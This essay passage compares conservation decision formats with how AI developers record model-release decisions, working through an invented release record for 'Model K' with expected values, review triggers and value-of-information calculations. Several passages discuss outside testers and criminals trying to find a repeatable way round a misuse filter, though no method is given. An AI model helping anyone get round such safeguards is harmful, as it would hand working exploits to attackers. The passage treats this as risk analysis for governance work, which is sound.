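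Readers need the written justification more than any other part of the report. When Christie retold the toad story for a wider audience, he had the warden consider the same three actions and conclude that both fencing and carrying toads could be justified. The scores are compatible with either version's decision, so readers can learn only from the warden's explanation why volunteers are or are not carrying toads.

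Christie and colleagues chose to keep users' entries private unless their organisation publishes the report, because organisations with sensitive data might otherwise not use the tool. They acknowledge that the tool cannot stop a user from ignoring inconvenient studies, but expect openness to counteract this because other people can see what the user left out. This depends on somebody reading the report, and a small trust may have nobody with time to do so.

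Users can spend anything from an hour to several days on the tool, and Christie recommends matching the effort to the risk. Choosing a type of owl box for a farm needs little research because a mistake would do little harm. Changing how a whole estate manages its grassland to help owls could be expensive and hard to put right, so it deserves a thorough search.

### Structured decision making and the weighted score

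Structured decision making is designed for groups whose members want different things. Such groups find it harder to weigh options informally than a warden working alone does. *Making Tough Choices*, a 2018 guide to conservation methods by Bower, Brownscombe and colleagues, describes the approach as combining scientific information with the values of the people affected. The guide recommends it especially when those people do not yet share a clear idea of the problem.

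Suppose, to take an invented example, that a trust owns a wet meadow where lapwings nest. It would work through five stages:

- Problem: lapwings are declining, and the trust has to decide how to manage the meadow for the next five years. "Save the lapwing" would be too broad to guide a choice.
- Objectives: more breeding pairs, lower costs and a public footpath that stays open.
- Alternatives: keep mowing, graze the meadow with cattle, or raise the water level.
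- Consequences: what each alternative would probably do for each objective.
- Trade-offs: how much of one objective the trust would give up for another.

Afterwards the trust carries out its choice and monitors the results. It sets out the consequences in a grid known as a consequence table.

| Objective | Keep mowing | Graze with cattle | Raise the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding pairs of lapwings in year five | 10 | 22 | 30 |
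| Cost over five years | £20,000 | £50,000 | £80,000 |
| Days a year the footpath is open | 350 | 300 | 150 |

If one option were worse than another in every row, the trust could discard it without any discussion of values. Here each option has something in its favour. The trust could simply talk the trade-offs through with the table in front of it, or it could calculate a weighted score for each option:

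V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

In this formula, a is an option, vᵢ(a) is how well it does on objective i on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight the trust gives that objective, with all the weights adding up to 1. The simplest way to calculate vᵢ(a) is to score the worst figure in a row 0 and the best 1, and to place the others in proportion between them. Grazing would produce 22 pairs, compared with 10 for the worst option and 30 for the best, so it scores (22 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.6.

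Suppose the trust's ecologist gives lapwings a weight of 0.7, cost 0.2 and the footpath 0.1. Grazing then scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.595. The treasurer, who also represents local walkers, prefers weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

| | Keep mowing | Graze with cattle | Raise the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for lapwings | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Score for cost | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score for the footpath | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
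| Total with the ecologist's weights | 0.30 | 0.595 | 0.70 |
| Total with the treasurer's weights | 0.70 | 0.605 | 0.30 |

The ecologist's weights rank raising the water first and mowing last, and the treasurer's weights reverse that order. The two agree on every prediction, so another season of bird surveys would not necessarily settle their disagreement. Without the table, they might have spent the meeting arguing about how many lapwings to expect.

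The trust can also work out how much the weights affect the result. Grazing comes first whenever lapwings receive a weight between about 0.38 and 0.61 and the rest is split equally between cost and the footpath. Two trustees who would give lapwings 0.45 and 0.55 therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should choose cattle. A record that includes this range is more useful than one with a single set of weights, since later readers can see whether their own priorities would have changed the result.

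The calculation can mislead people who apply it mechanically. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, buying the next field and flooding that too, which would cost £200,000 but bring no more lapwings or better access than raising the water on the existing meadow alone. Nobody would choose it, but £200,000 is now the worst cost in the table, so grazing looks cheap by comparison and its cost score rises from 0.5 to 0.83. With the treasurer's weights, grazing now totals 0.74 and overtakes mowing at 0.70.

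The mistake is keeping the old weight. The treasurer gave cost a weight of 0.4 when the cheapest and most expensive options differed by £60,000, but they now differ by £180,000. If the treasurer raises the weight to match, mowing ranks first again. A record should therefore state the range of outcomes that each weight refers to, because a weight of 0.4 means very little without it.

Adding up scores also implies that enough of one good thing can make up for a lack of another. If the law required the trust to keep the footpath open for at least 200 days a year, no number of lapwings would make up for closing it, so the trust should rule out raising the water before calculating any scores.

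Bower and colleagues note that a group can finish a simple case with this method in less than a day. On a larger scale, New South Wales has used a related approach to choose among projects for threatened species. Experts estimate each project's benefits, chance of success and cost, and the state combines these into a priority score. It then groups projects into bands based on the confidence interval around each score, which makes it less likely to fund one project ahead of another because of a difference too small to be meaningful.

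### Assumptions in the Conservation Standards

The consequence table contains no reason to believe its prediction of 30 lapwing pairs. Conservationists often supply such reasons in a theory of change, an account of how an action is supposed to bring about a result. The Conservation Standards, formerly the Open Standards for the Practice of Conservation, include a theory of change in project planning. A partnership of conservation groups, government agencies, funders and businesses maintains the standards, which Bower and colleagues consider arguably one of the most commonly applied frameworks of their kind.

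Conservation Evidence, which organises its own toolkit around version 4.0 of the Standards, lists five stages. Staff assess the situation, plan, implement the plan, analyse the results and adapt to them, and share what they have learned. The planning stage produces a plan for monitoring as well as one for action. To connect the two, project teams can draw a results chain, a diagram that leads from the action through a series of intermediate results to the final goal. Each link is an assumption that could be false. The warden's fence might have a chain like this one:

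1. The toads do not climb over the fence, because it is high enough.
2. They follow it to the watercourses beside the road.
3. Fewer toads cross the road, so fewer die.
4. Because fewer die, the population stops declining.

Staff could check each link separately by watching the fence on wet nights, counting dead toads on the road and counting strings of spawn in the ponds each spring. If the population kept falling, they could see where the plan had failed. If toads were climbing the fence, it would need to be higher. A decline with no dead toads on the road would suggest that something other than traffic was killing them.

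Setting out the chain also reveals a weakness in the warden's reasoning. The warden rejected toad-carrying because it had not stopped populations from declining elsewhere, which is a doubt about the fourth link, but a fence depends on that link too. The planned trial would compare only road deaths, so the warden could accept the fence without checking whether it prevents population decline, even though toad-carrying was rejected for failing to do so. There may be a good reason to treat the two differently, for instance that a fence works all night and volunteers go home, but the warden would have to write it down.

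Bower and colleagues mention one success, the Jane Goodall Institute's use of the Standards near Lake Tanganyika, where protection of chimpanzee habitat rose by 26 per cent. They don't compare this area with a similar one whose managers planned differently, so the increase might have happened without the Standards.

### Adaptive management

In adaptive management, managers keep checking their assumptions as they work. *Adaptive management of biological systems* (Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, 2013) reviews the research on this approach and divides it into six steps. Managers agree on goals with the people affected, specify several options (which may include doing nothing), and decide how they will interpret the results, usually with a model of the ecosystem, a careful experimental design or both. They then act, monitor what happens and adjust what they do.

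The third step distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error. If the lapwings increase after the trust raises the water, the cause might be a run of mild springs. The trust can learn more if it wrote down beforehand what it expected in good and bad years, or if it left part of the meadow alone for comparison. Comparison is not always possible. Managers of the Colorado River can release water from the Glen Canyon Dam, but they have no second river to compare it with, so they have to build several competing models of the river and check which best predicts the effects of each release.

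Managers also face a conflict between getting the best result now and learning how to get better results later. In passive adaptive management, they choose what looks best and learn from it. In active adaptive management, they choose actions partly to learn from them. The trust could raise the water across the whole meadow, but then it would never learn whether the forecast for cattle was right. Or it could flood one half and graze the other, and learn about both, but it would lose some lapwings in the worse half. Westgate and colleagues do not think active management is always preferable, because more knowledge is not worth a sacrifice if it would hardly change what the managers do.

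The trust can use the weighted score to decide in advance when to review its decision. With the ecologist's weights, grazing scored 0.595. Raising the water scores zero for cost and access, so its total is 0.7 times its lapwing score. To beat grazing, it needs a lapwing score above 0.85, which means more than 27 pairs. The trust could therefore record that it will reopen the decision if the count in year five is 27 or lower. At 24 pairs, for example, raising the water would score only 0.49, and grazing would be the better option. Since one cold spring could lower the count, the trust might use a three-year average instead.

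A trigger of this kind follows from the reasons for the decision, so a successor can work out why the trust chose 27 pairs. The trigger also depends on the ecologist's weights. If the trust had used the treasurer's weights, it would have kept mowing, and 27 pairs would have had no significance.

### Whether the tools are used, and whether they help

Conservation managers played a large part in designing the Evidence-to-Decision tool. Christie and colleagues worked with nine organisations, including the Woodland Trust, Froglife and a farming company, and tested successive versions on real cases. They also tested it with master's students who had at least three years' professional experience. In response, they added more guidance on bias, the summary table and the scores for uncertainty.

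Christie and colleagues report that many people who tested the prototype were working to make it part of their organisations' routine. According to Christie, people have used it to decide, among other things, how to control mink, improve woodland for dormice and help little terns breed. Conservation Evidence was still offering the tool in January 2025, and recommended it particularly to individual landowners, reserve managers and small charities.

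Christie and colleagues do not say how many people use the tool. *Co-designing a toolkit for evidence-based decision making in conservation* (2023) reports that the Cambridge group had engaged with more than 1,100 named people since 2004, but that figure covers the group's whole programme and includes funders and other academics. Christie and colleagues also did not compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, so managers may like the tool and keep using it without making better decisions.

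There is more evidence on the narrower question of whether managers change their minds when given a good summary of the research. Walsh and colleagues surveyed 92 conservation practitioners, mostly from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, about 28 ways to protect birds from predators. The methods ranged from removing rats and other mammals from islands to deterring cats with lion dung. The participants first reported which methods they knew and had used. They then read a summary of the studies on each method and said whether they were now more or less likely to use it.

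On average, the participants changed their minds about 45.7 per cent of the methods, and 85 of the 92 changed their minds about at least one. They moved towards methods that the studies supported and away from those without good evidence. For example, 47 per cent became more likely to use artificial nests that discourage predators, and most of these people had never used them. Those who did not change their minds were often already using the most effective methods, so they had no need to change.

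People with long experience changed their minds less often, although they knew no more about the research beforehand than their junior colleagues. Walsh and colleagues suggest that some of them had found good methods through trial and error or advice. But others may have been reluctant to give up old habits, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Walsh and colleagues measured what participants intended to do, but did not check what they later did. The participants had volunteered, so sceptics of research were probably under-represented, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. The study also had no comparison group that read something else. Ten experts rated the methods' effectiveness from the same summary that the participants read, so the match between the ratings and the participants' new intentions shows that people understood what they had read. Bird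 counts would be needed to show that the new intentions would protect more birds.

Walsh and colleagues also cite a medical trial by McGowan and colleagues that did have a control group. Some doctors received quick answers to their clinical questions from a library service, and others sent questions but received no answer. Decisions improved in 63 per cent of cases in the first group and about 15 per cent in the second, but the trial defined "improved" broadly. Doctors in the first group prescribed a more effective treatment in only about 20 per cent of cases. In the other improved cases, they learned or remembered something relevant.

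These results support giving decision-makers better evidence, which is one function of the Evidence-to-Decision tool. They do not show whether writing down the options, scores and reasons also helps, because neither study asked anyone to do that. Sutherland co-wrote the article that Mongabay covered, the bird study, the summary that the study's participants read, and the paper on the tool. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but a test by someone with no stake in the tool would be stronger evidence.

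The best evidence on adaptive management concerns how seldom people carry it through. In October 2011 Westgate and colleagues searched for English-language articles on the subject in ecology and related fields and found 1,336. Only 61, fewer than 5 per cent, claimed to describe adaptive management in practice, and these covered 54 projects. Half of the projects had quantitative results. Only 13 had an ecosystem model to compare the results with, although the paper's abstract describes the same 13 as the projects with published monitoring data.

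Even those 13 varied greatly in how fully they applied the six steps. Nine said they monitored at regular intervals, and most had lasted ten years or less, which is short for a slow-breeding animal or a forest. Another 58 articles described projects that were still being set up. Many of these articles were recent, so some of the projects may have matured since, but Westgate and colleagues also considered that most projects may never get past planning. *Adaptive management*, another review, quotes researchers who found few successful applications and high rates of failure.

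Some obstacles have little to do with effort. If only a few populations of a rare frog survive, managers cannot divide them into groups and try a different treatment on each. Over large areas, the people who use the land or water may not agree to an experiment. Westgate and colleagues could also count only work published in journals, so their figures would miss a reserve that monitors its lapwings every spring and adjusts the water level without publishing the results.

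## An AI release decision written in a conservation format

Conservation managers and AI developers both must act on incomplete evidence, but they record different parts of the decision. The table's conservation column draws on the Evidence-to-Decision tool, structured decision making and the Conservation Standards, and its AI column draws on company policies, system cards and the EU Code of Practice.

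| Element | Conservation formats | AI release documents | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Come first and determine which actions are worth considering | Policies start from limits on risk; a system card may mention a purpose, such as cyber defence | Conservation |
| Alternatives | A list made before any assessment, with reasons for each choice and rejection | No duty found at Anthropic or OpenAI to list them | Conservation |
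| Sources of evidence | Research, the organisation's own data and personal experience, in separate fields | Long reports of tests, sometimes with outside review | AI |
| Weight of evidence | A certainty score for each entry, which the user chooses | Discussion in prose, which outside reviewers sometimes dispute | Conservation for clarity, AI for scrutiny |
| Costs and values | Separate entries for money, side effects and acceptability | Anthropic weighs benefits against risks by no set method; OpenAI's rule on accepting risk omits benefits | Conservation |
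| Assumptions | A results chain from the action to the goal | Sometimes a safety case, with evidence for each claim | AI, where a safety case exists |
| Dissent | No field in the tool; different weights can reveal it | Anthropic's internal critics reach the deciders and trustees, but not the public | AI, narrowly |
| Decider | Usually the manager who fills in the form | Anthropic's policy names two executives; accounts of the 2026 decisions name nobody | AI on paper, neither in practice |
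| Monitoring | Part of the plan, though few projects carry it through | Signatories of the EU Code must update their reports | Conservation for design, AI for enforcement |
| Publication | Private unless the organisation publishes the report | Public with redactions, or confidential to a regulator | AI |

The conservation formats are better at recording the choice, while AI developers give far more detail about their evidence. The warden's entry on the trial tunnel is one sentence long, and a signatory of the EU Code could not describe a test so briefly. But the warden's successor can find out in a minute why the reserve has no tunnels, whereas Anthropic's April system card does not explain why the public did not get a filtered version of Mythos Preview.

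The Evidence-to-Decision tool would not be enough by itself for such a decision. Conservation Evidence's *Offline template for the evidence-to-decision tool* describes it as only a starting point for major decisions, which need a fuller method such as structured decision making. A release record could use the tool's headings, but it also needs a consequence table.

### An invented record for Model K

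Suppose Model K's board had used such a format on 3 June. The record below is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. In it, "the safeguards hold" means that misuse of the hosted service stays below the company's limit for twelve months.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 June, written at the meeting |
| Question | Who should have hosted access to Model K over the next twelve months? The product team proposed general release |
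| Why it was unsettled | The misuse filter did well in tests but had run for only two weeks |
| Objectives | Help people repair software; keep working exploits from criminals |
| Options | General release; limited release to 40 security firms; delay. The board dropped a plan for 400 firms because staff could not vet them all |
| Evidence | May test report, 6 exploits in 400 attempts (moderate weight); two weeks of filter logs (low weight). The company produced both |
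| Main assumption | The safeguards hold with probability 0.8, the median of seven estimates that members wrote down before the discussion |
| Values | General release: 100 if the safeguards hold, −400 if they fail. Limited release: 40 or −20. Delay: 0 in both cases. A unit is one hundredth of the expected public benefit of a successful general release |
| Rule | General release needs an exploit rate under 2 per cent and adequate experience with the filter. Experience is adequate once general release has the highest expected value |
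| Decision | Limited release until 1 September |
| Decider and dissent | The release board, by five votes to two. The two dissenters put the probability at 0.9 and preferred general release |
| Who else could intervene | The head of security could have blocked access and did not; the chief executive can reverse the decision |
| What it does not establish | That Model K is safe for the general public |
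| Conditions | The filter stays on and the exploit rate stays under 2 per cent |
| Monitoring and review | Outside testers attack the filter in July and August. The board reopens the decision on 1 September, or earlier if the probability rises above 0.86 or falls below 0.33 |
| What a reader can repeat | The exploit rate and the arithmetic, but not the judgements of probability and value |
| Challenge | Anyone with contrary test results may write to the board, which replies within 14 days |
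| Publication | The regulator receives everything; the public version omits details of successful exploits |

The record answers the ten questions that Brandes proposes and adds the options, the values and the people who could have intervened. Christie and colleagues ask users to note the time horizon of any cost. This record should do the same, because a filter that works for a month may fail within a year.

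To find an option's expected value, the board multiplies its value in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results. General release, for example, gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−400) = 0.

| Option | If the safeguards hold (0.8) | If they fail (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | −400 | 0 |
| Limited release | 40 | −20 | 28 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The board therefore chooses limited release. General release would probably succeed, but it is worth no more than delay because a one-in-five chance of losing 400 cancels out a four-in-five chance of gaining 100. At a probability of 0.9, general release is worth 50 and limited release 34, so the two dissenters could accept every value in the table and still vote for general release. They disagree with the majority about the filter, and further tests could settle this.

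### Deriving the review triggers

If p is the probability that the safeguards hold, general release is worth 100p − 400(1 − p), or 500p − 400. Limited release is worth 40p − 20(1 − p), or 60p − 20. General release is better when

500p − 400 > 60p − 20, which means p > 380/440, or about 0.86.

Delay is better than limited release when 60p − 20 is negative, which means p is below one third. Between the two thresholds, the board should keep access limited to the 40 firms.

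The board cannot measure this probability directly, so it also has to work out what evidence would move its estimate that far. This is easier to calculate with odds. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the safeguards will hold. General release needs odds of about 6.3 to 1, so new evidence would justify it only if that evidence were at least 1.58 times as likely with safeguards that will hold as with safeguards that will fail. Delay needs odds of 1 to 2, so the evidence would have to be more than eight times as likely with safeguards that will fail as with safeguards that will hold.

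The summer test could meet either standard. Suppose the board thinks the testers have a 90 per cent chance of finding a repeatable way round the filter if the safeguards will fail, and a 10 per cent chance if they will hold. The board's probability that the safeguards will hold would then rise to 0.97 after a clean result and fall to 0.31 after a successful attack. The board can state its triggers plainly: if the testers find no repeatable way round the filter by 1 September, it will consider general release, and if they find one, it will suspend the firms' access.

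The record should also state what happens to access while the board investigates a report of a successful attack. One of Brandes's artificial records, for an advertising image, suspends publication while a rights holder's challenge is open. Without such a rule, the 40 firms could keep using a broken filter for the 14 days the board has to reply.

### What further testing is worth

Before paying for a test, a decider can calculate the most that any test could be worth. Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, explain the method to ecologists. The expected value of perfect information is the average result if the decider learns the truth before choosing, minus the result of the best choice without that knowledge:

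EVPI = E[maxₐ V(a, s)] − maxₐ E[V(a, s)]

Here V(a, s) is the value of action a if the true state of the world is s, and E is the average over the possible states.

In their hypothetical example, 100 threatened frogs live at a single site. Managers can leave them alone or move 50 to a new site, which has an even chance of harbouring a deadly fungus. After ten years, moving frogs would result in 135 if the new site is clean and 55 if it is infected, an average of 95. Leaving them alone would result in 100, so the managers should do that. If they knew beforehand whether the new site was infected, they would move frogs only if it was clean and would have 117.5 on average, so perfect information is worth 17.5 frogs.

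A real test is worth less. Canessa and colleagues consider a skin test on one amphibian already at the site. It detects the fungus 73 per cent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 6 per cent of the time when it is absent. (Their text swaps the two error rates, but their calculation uses them correctly.) The test is worth 10.4 frogs. It would be worth nothing if the managers already put the chance of infection below 6 per cent or above 74 per cent, because neither result would change their decision.

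With perfect information, Model K's board would choose general release if the safeguards would hold and delay if they would not. The expected value would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 units, compared with 28 for limited release now. Perfect information is worth 80 − 28 = 52 units, and no test of the safeguards can be worth more than that. If running a proposed test would lose 60 units of value, the board can reject it without examining its design.

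Below that limit, the value depends on whether the result could change the decision. The table compares the summer test with a weaker one.

| | Summer test | Weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a way round safeguards that will fail | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of a false alarm if they will hold | 10% | 10% |
| Probability that they hold after a clean result | 0.973 | 0.857 |
| Probability that they hold after a successful attack | 0.308 | 0.500 |
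| Best option after a clean result | General release | Limited release |
| Best option after a successful attack | Delay | Limited release |
| Value of the test, if the result came at once | 36 | 0 |

The board would choose limited release whatever the weaker test found, so the test is useless for this decision, even though a clean result would look reassuring in a system card. If a developer lists its tests without saying which results would have changed its decision, readers cannot tell which tests could have affected the release.

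A test also loses value while the board waits for the result. The summer test takes three of the twelve months. If benefits and harms build up evenly, limited release yields 7 units during those months, and acting on the result yields 48 over the other nine. The total is 55, which is 27 more than limited release would yield over the whole year, so the test is worth 27 units, less its cost. *Value of information in natural resource management* measures the value of perfect information against the best plan that already includes learning. By that standard, knowing the truth on 3 June would add only 25 units, because the board already intends to run the test.

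In *When to Monitor and When to Act*, Bennett et al. (2018) warn that managers cannot work out when to stop monitoring and act from an analysis that leaves out the cost and time of monitoring. They add that every decision carries risk, including the decision to monitor, and that their method cannot account for the value of discovering unknown threats. The same limit applies to Model K, because the 52 units cover only the question of whether the safeguards hold. If outside testers might also discover a danger missing from the table, such as the model helping people sabotage power stations, their work could be worth more than the supposed maximum.

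### Changing one estimate of harm

Limited release is the best option for any probability between 0.33 and 0.86, so the board does not need an exact probability. The board needs to be more careful about the estimate of 400 units of harm, because general release becomes better than limited release if that estimate falls below 260.

Suppose a rival releases a similar tool with no filter on 20 June. Criminals now have less to gain from Model K, so the product team asks the board to lower the harm from 400 to 250. This change alone would make general release the best option, worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 30, compared with 28 for limited release. The probability at which general release becomes best would fall from 0.86 to 0.79, just below the board's estimate of 0.8.

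This is a small example of Anthropic's marginal risk analysis, and the record shows that the product team applied it only to harms. The rival's tool also helps people repair software, so the team should have lowered its estimate of Model K's benefits too. If the benefits fall by a tenth, general release is worth 22 and limited release about 25, so the original decision stands. A board that wrote only "competitors already offer similar capabilities" could have counted the smaller harm and overlooked the smaller benefit.

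The other harm estimate, the damage from a failure among the 40 firms, matters much less. Limited release remains better than delay unless that damage exceeds 160, eight times the board's figure. Critics should therefore focus mainly on the estimate of 400.

A board that compares options by expected value also treats a gamble as equal to its average result. Canessa and colleagues note that decision-makers who are not risk-neutral can replace the outcomes with utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad they consider each outcome. A board that considered the large loss twice as bad as its numerical size would enter −800, giving general release an expected utility of −80.

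### Uses in AI so far

Researchers have begun to apply such calculations to AI releases. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models, in weekly rounds, a laboratory that can release an AI system to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or withhold it from both defenders and attackers. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about 63 days to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch.

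Because the attackers' route is shorter, giving everyone a better model does not help the defenders much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defenders' losses hardly change. Defenders do better if they have the new model while attackers still have the old one. For Mythos Preview, the best policy in the main calculation is 24 weeks of exclusive access for defenders, after which the laboratory's cost of waiting outweighs the gain.

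Landolt and colleagues then varied their estimates of what the models can do, 150 times for each of four releases. Giving defenders a head start came out best in 80 to 95 per cent of the runs. Checking the range over which Model K's decision stays the same is a less thorough version of this test. The inputs are weak, however. The estimates came from five security-expert personas, all played by one language model, GPT-5.1, so the differences between them probably understate the real uncertainty. No public data supports the estimate of the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues therefore present the result as support for a strategy, not for an exact number of weeks.

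They also assume that attackers cannot obtain the new model during the head start. At the illustrative rate in Commey's model of delay, an attacker would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. Together, the two models support a short head start better than a long one.

*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses the value of information for a different decision, whether to fund a trial of an AI application. It treats perfect information only as an upper bound and calculates the value of what the specific trial could teach. It advises against funding a trial that costs more than that value, unless someone has stated another good reason for it. Its example of a test that answers the wrong question is a "shadow run", which reveals the system's errors but not its value. Such a run is worth nothing as evidence of value, although the information about risk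 may justify it.

Landolt and colleagues interpret Anthropic's partner programme after the fact and do not report that Anthropic used their method. Published examples from developers are hard to find. A company could make such calculations privately and would have commercial reasons not to publish the values.

### Limits of the analogy

The warden could consult 32 studies of tunnels, mostly by people with no stake in that reserve, but Model K's developer produced both items of evidence in its record and would profit from a favourable reading of them. METR's discovery that Anthropic had miscounted its own staff survey shows why the record should identify who produced each item, and why an outsider should check the items the decision depends on.

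Conservation managers also repeat similar decisions. An organisation that builds 30 fences, each with an estimated 80 per cent chance of working, can later check whether about 24 did. A developer releases few comparable models, so it may never find out whether its 80 per cent estimates are accurate. But the developer can get test results faster, because testers can make 400 attempts on a filter in a short time, while the warden has to wait for the next migration.

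Attackers look for the weakest point in a filter, which toads do not do with a fence. The probability that Model K's safeguards hold therefore depends partly on how many people try to break them, which depends on who has access. Using 0.8 for both general and limited release is too simple, and probably makes general release look better than it should. Publishing the record could lower the probability further if attackers used it to find weak points.

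Rivals also complicate the values. The record assigns 0 to delay because it counts benefits to the public. If the company counted its own lost sales, delay might be worth −30, and general release would look better than waiting. Landolt and colleagues observe that a laboratory that weighs its private cost of delay may choose a shorter head start than is best for society. A record therefore has to state whose gains and losses it includes, which the managers of a nature reserve can more often take for granted.

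The greatest difficulty is with steps that nobody can undo. Suppose the company could choose general release on 3 June and correct it after the summer test. If it hosts the model and can limit the damage by closing access, the plan is worth 0 for the first three months and 48 for the rest, only 7 less than starting with the 40 firms. If it publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them after the test, so the plan is worth 0, which is 55 less than starting with the firms. A table that compares each option once, as the board's did, does not show this difference, so a developer considering publication should compare sequences of decisions.

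Some conservation decisions are irreversible too, such as moving frogs to an infected site. Christie and colleagues ask users to note whether an action avoids harm, reduces it, repairs it or compensates for it, and to prefer the first two. The same preference suits a model release, because a company can refuse an attacker an account but cannot retrieve an exploit the attacker has already saved.

### The objection of false precision

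A critic could say that the board invented the 0.8 and the 400, and that multiplying two guesses makes the result look more reliable than it is. Executives may remember "28" and forget where it came from. Someone who wants general release can also lower the harm to 250 and present the choice as a calculation. Conservationists have similar doubts. According to Applied Ecologists Blog's *A dilemma in conservation practice* (2014), they seldom use value-of-information analysis because they seldom put a financial value on their goals.

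But the board relies on such judgements whether or not it writes them down. Anyone who prefers limited to general release must believe that the filter is not reliable enough, given the harm its failure would cause. If the board gives numbers, a reader can see how reliable it thinks the filter is and how much harm it expects from a failure, and can substitute other figures. A table of values would also make it easier to compare what different companies mean by an "acceptable" risk, a problem that Ziosi and colleagues leave open.

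The reply is convincing for the probability. Any value between 0.33 and 0.86 leads to the same choice, so it hardly matters that nobody can justify exactly 0.8, and recording the range avoids unnecessary precision. The objection is stronger for rare and enormous harms, where honest estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred and lead to different choices. A board in that position would do better to set a firm limit first, as the trust did for its footpath, and use the calculation only to choose among options within that limit.

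## Whether recorded reasons improve later judgement

A record like the one for Model K takes time to write, but it could help in three ways. The board might make a better choice on 3 June because its members wrote down their reasons. Others might judge that choice more fairly if something went wrong in August. And the board might choose better next time, when it decides about Model L.

Documenting reasons can bring better decisions, protection from unfair criticism and lessons for successors, but a developer can get any of these benefits without the others. If the board writes its reasons only after voting, the record can't improve that vote but may still protect members from unfair criticism. If members argue thoroughly and then lose the notes, they may choose well, but their successors will have no record to learn from.

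Psychologists have studied all three effects, but none of the experiments described here involved the release of an AI model. They used quiz questions, invented insects, jam and medical cases. Brandes writes that nothing in his own work shows that decision records improve decisions. The experiments can still suggest which parts of a record are likely to help.

### Reasons for and reasons against

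People tend to trust their own answers too much. When they are 90 per cent sure, they are typically right only about 75 per cent of the time, and when they are certain, they are wrong about one time in five. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they favour and neglect the rest.

In the first experiment, volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they chose an answer and gave the probability that it was correct. For ten more, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each option and rated how strong each reason was. The table gives the results for the 68 people who completed the task properly.

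| | Ordinary questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the difference) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, and participants did barely better than that until they listed reasons. Listing reasons reduced overconfidence by a statistically significant amount. The rise in correct answers was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance.

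A second experiment, with 200 new volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. They chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then stated a probability. Overconfidence barely changed among those who wrote the best reason for their answer, falling from 9.8 points to 9.4. It fell from 7.4 points to 5.2 among those who wrote the best reason against their answer, and their stated probabilities matched their success rates significantly better. People who wrote one reason of each kind improved slightly, but not significantly. Their opposing reason often only qualified the supporting one.

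People also found the opposing reason hard to write. Of the 66 volunteers who had to supply one, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of their answer. Koriat and colleagues left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement was still significant with them included.

Filling in a field headed "rationale" is roughly the same task as writing one supporting reason, which had no effect, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. A field for the strongest argument against the preferred option is more likely to help. The record for Model K gives the dissenters' estimate of the probability but has no such field. The board should also fill in this field before the vote, because the larger improvement came in the experiment where people listed reasons before choosing. However, they also listed more reasons, which may be why they improved.

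A typical degree of overconfidence could change a vote. The two dissenters on Model K's board preferred general release because they thought the safeguards had a 0.9 probability of holding. When people give that probability to their quiz answers, they are typically right about 75% of the time. If the true probability for the safeguards were also 0.75, general release would be worth −25 units and limited release 25. The majority's choice is less sensitive to such an error. It is unclear whether experts on software security are as overconfident as people who answer quizzes.

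*Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on confidence, credits the 1980 study with the technique of asking people to "consider the alternative". It says a team can also reduce overconfidence by appointing a devil's advocate to argue the other side.

### Having to justify a decision to somebody

A board that sends its reasons to a regulator knows that somebody will read them. Psychologists call it process accountability when a board has to answer for how it decided, and outcome accountability when it has to answer for how things turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a handbook chapter, notes that most real systems combine the two. For example, a release board might have to explain its reasoning to the regulator while its members' bonuses depend on sales.

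*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people judged something from several clues. People who were accountable for how they made their judgements did better than those accountable for the results in relatively simple tasks, but not when the clues interacted.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, compared process accountability with no accountability at all. In their second experiment, 110 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from four features, such as the length of their legs and the number of spots on their backs. Each feature had a value from 0 to 5, and the correct answer was

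y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄.

Participants did not know the formula, but they learned the right answer after each of 250 practice bugs. Half of them also had to explain 20 of their judgements, without knowing in advance which ones, well enough for another person to make the same judgement. This is close to what Brandes means by re-deriving a decision. When participants later judged new bugs, those who had explained their judgements had an average error of 6.2 on a scale of about 50, compared with 5.8 for those who had not. The results were about 11 times as likely if explaining did not help as if it did.

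In the first experiment, with 144 people, the features interacted, so the effect of longer legs depended on the others. Explaining made no difference there either. Release decisions are probably more like this task, since a weak filter may matter much more when everyone has access than when 40 vetted firms do.

Explaining a judgement made people slightly less confident in it, but those who gave fuller and more informative reasons were no more accurate than the rest. If the same holds for release boards, a reviewer cannot infer from a well-written rationale that the decision was good.

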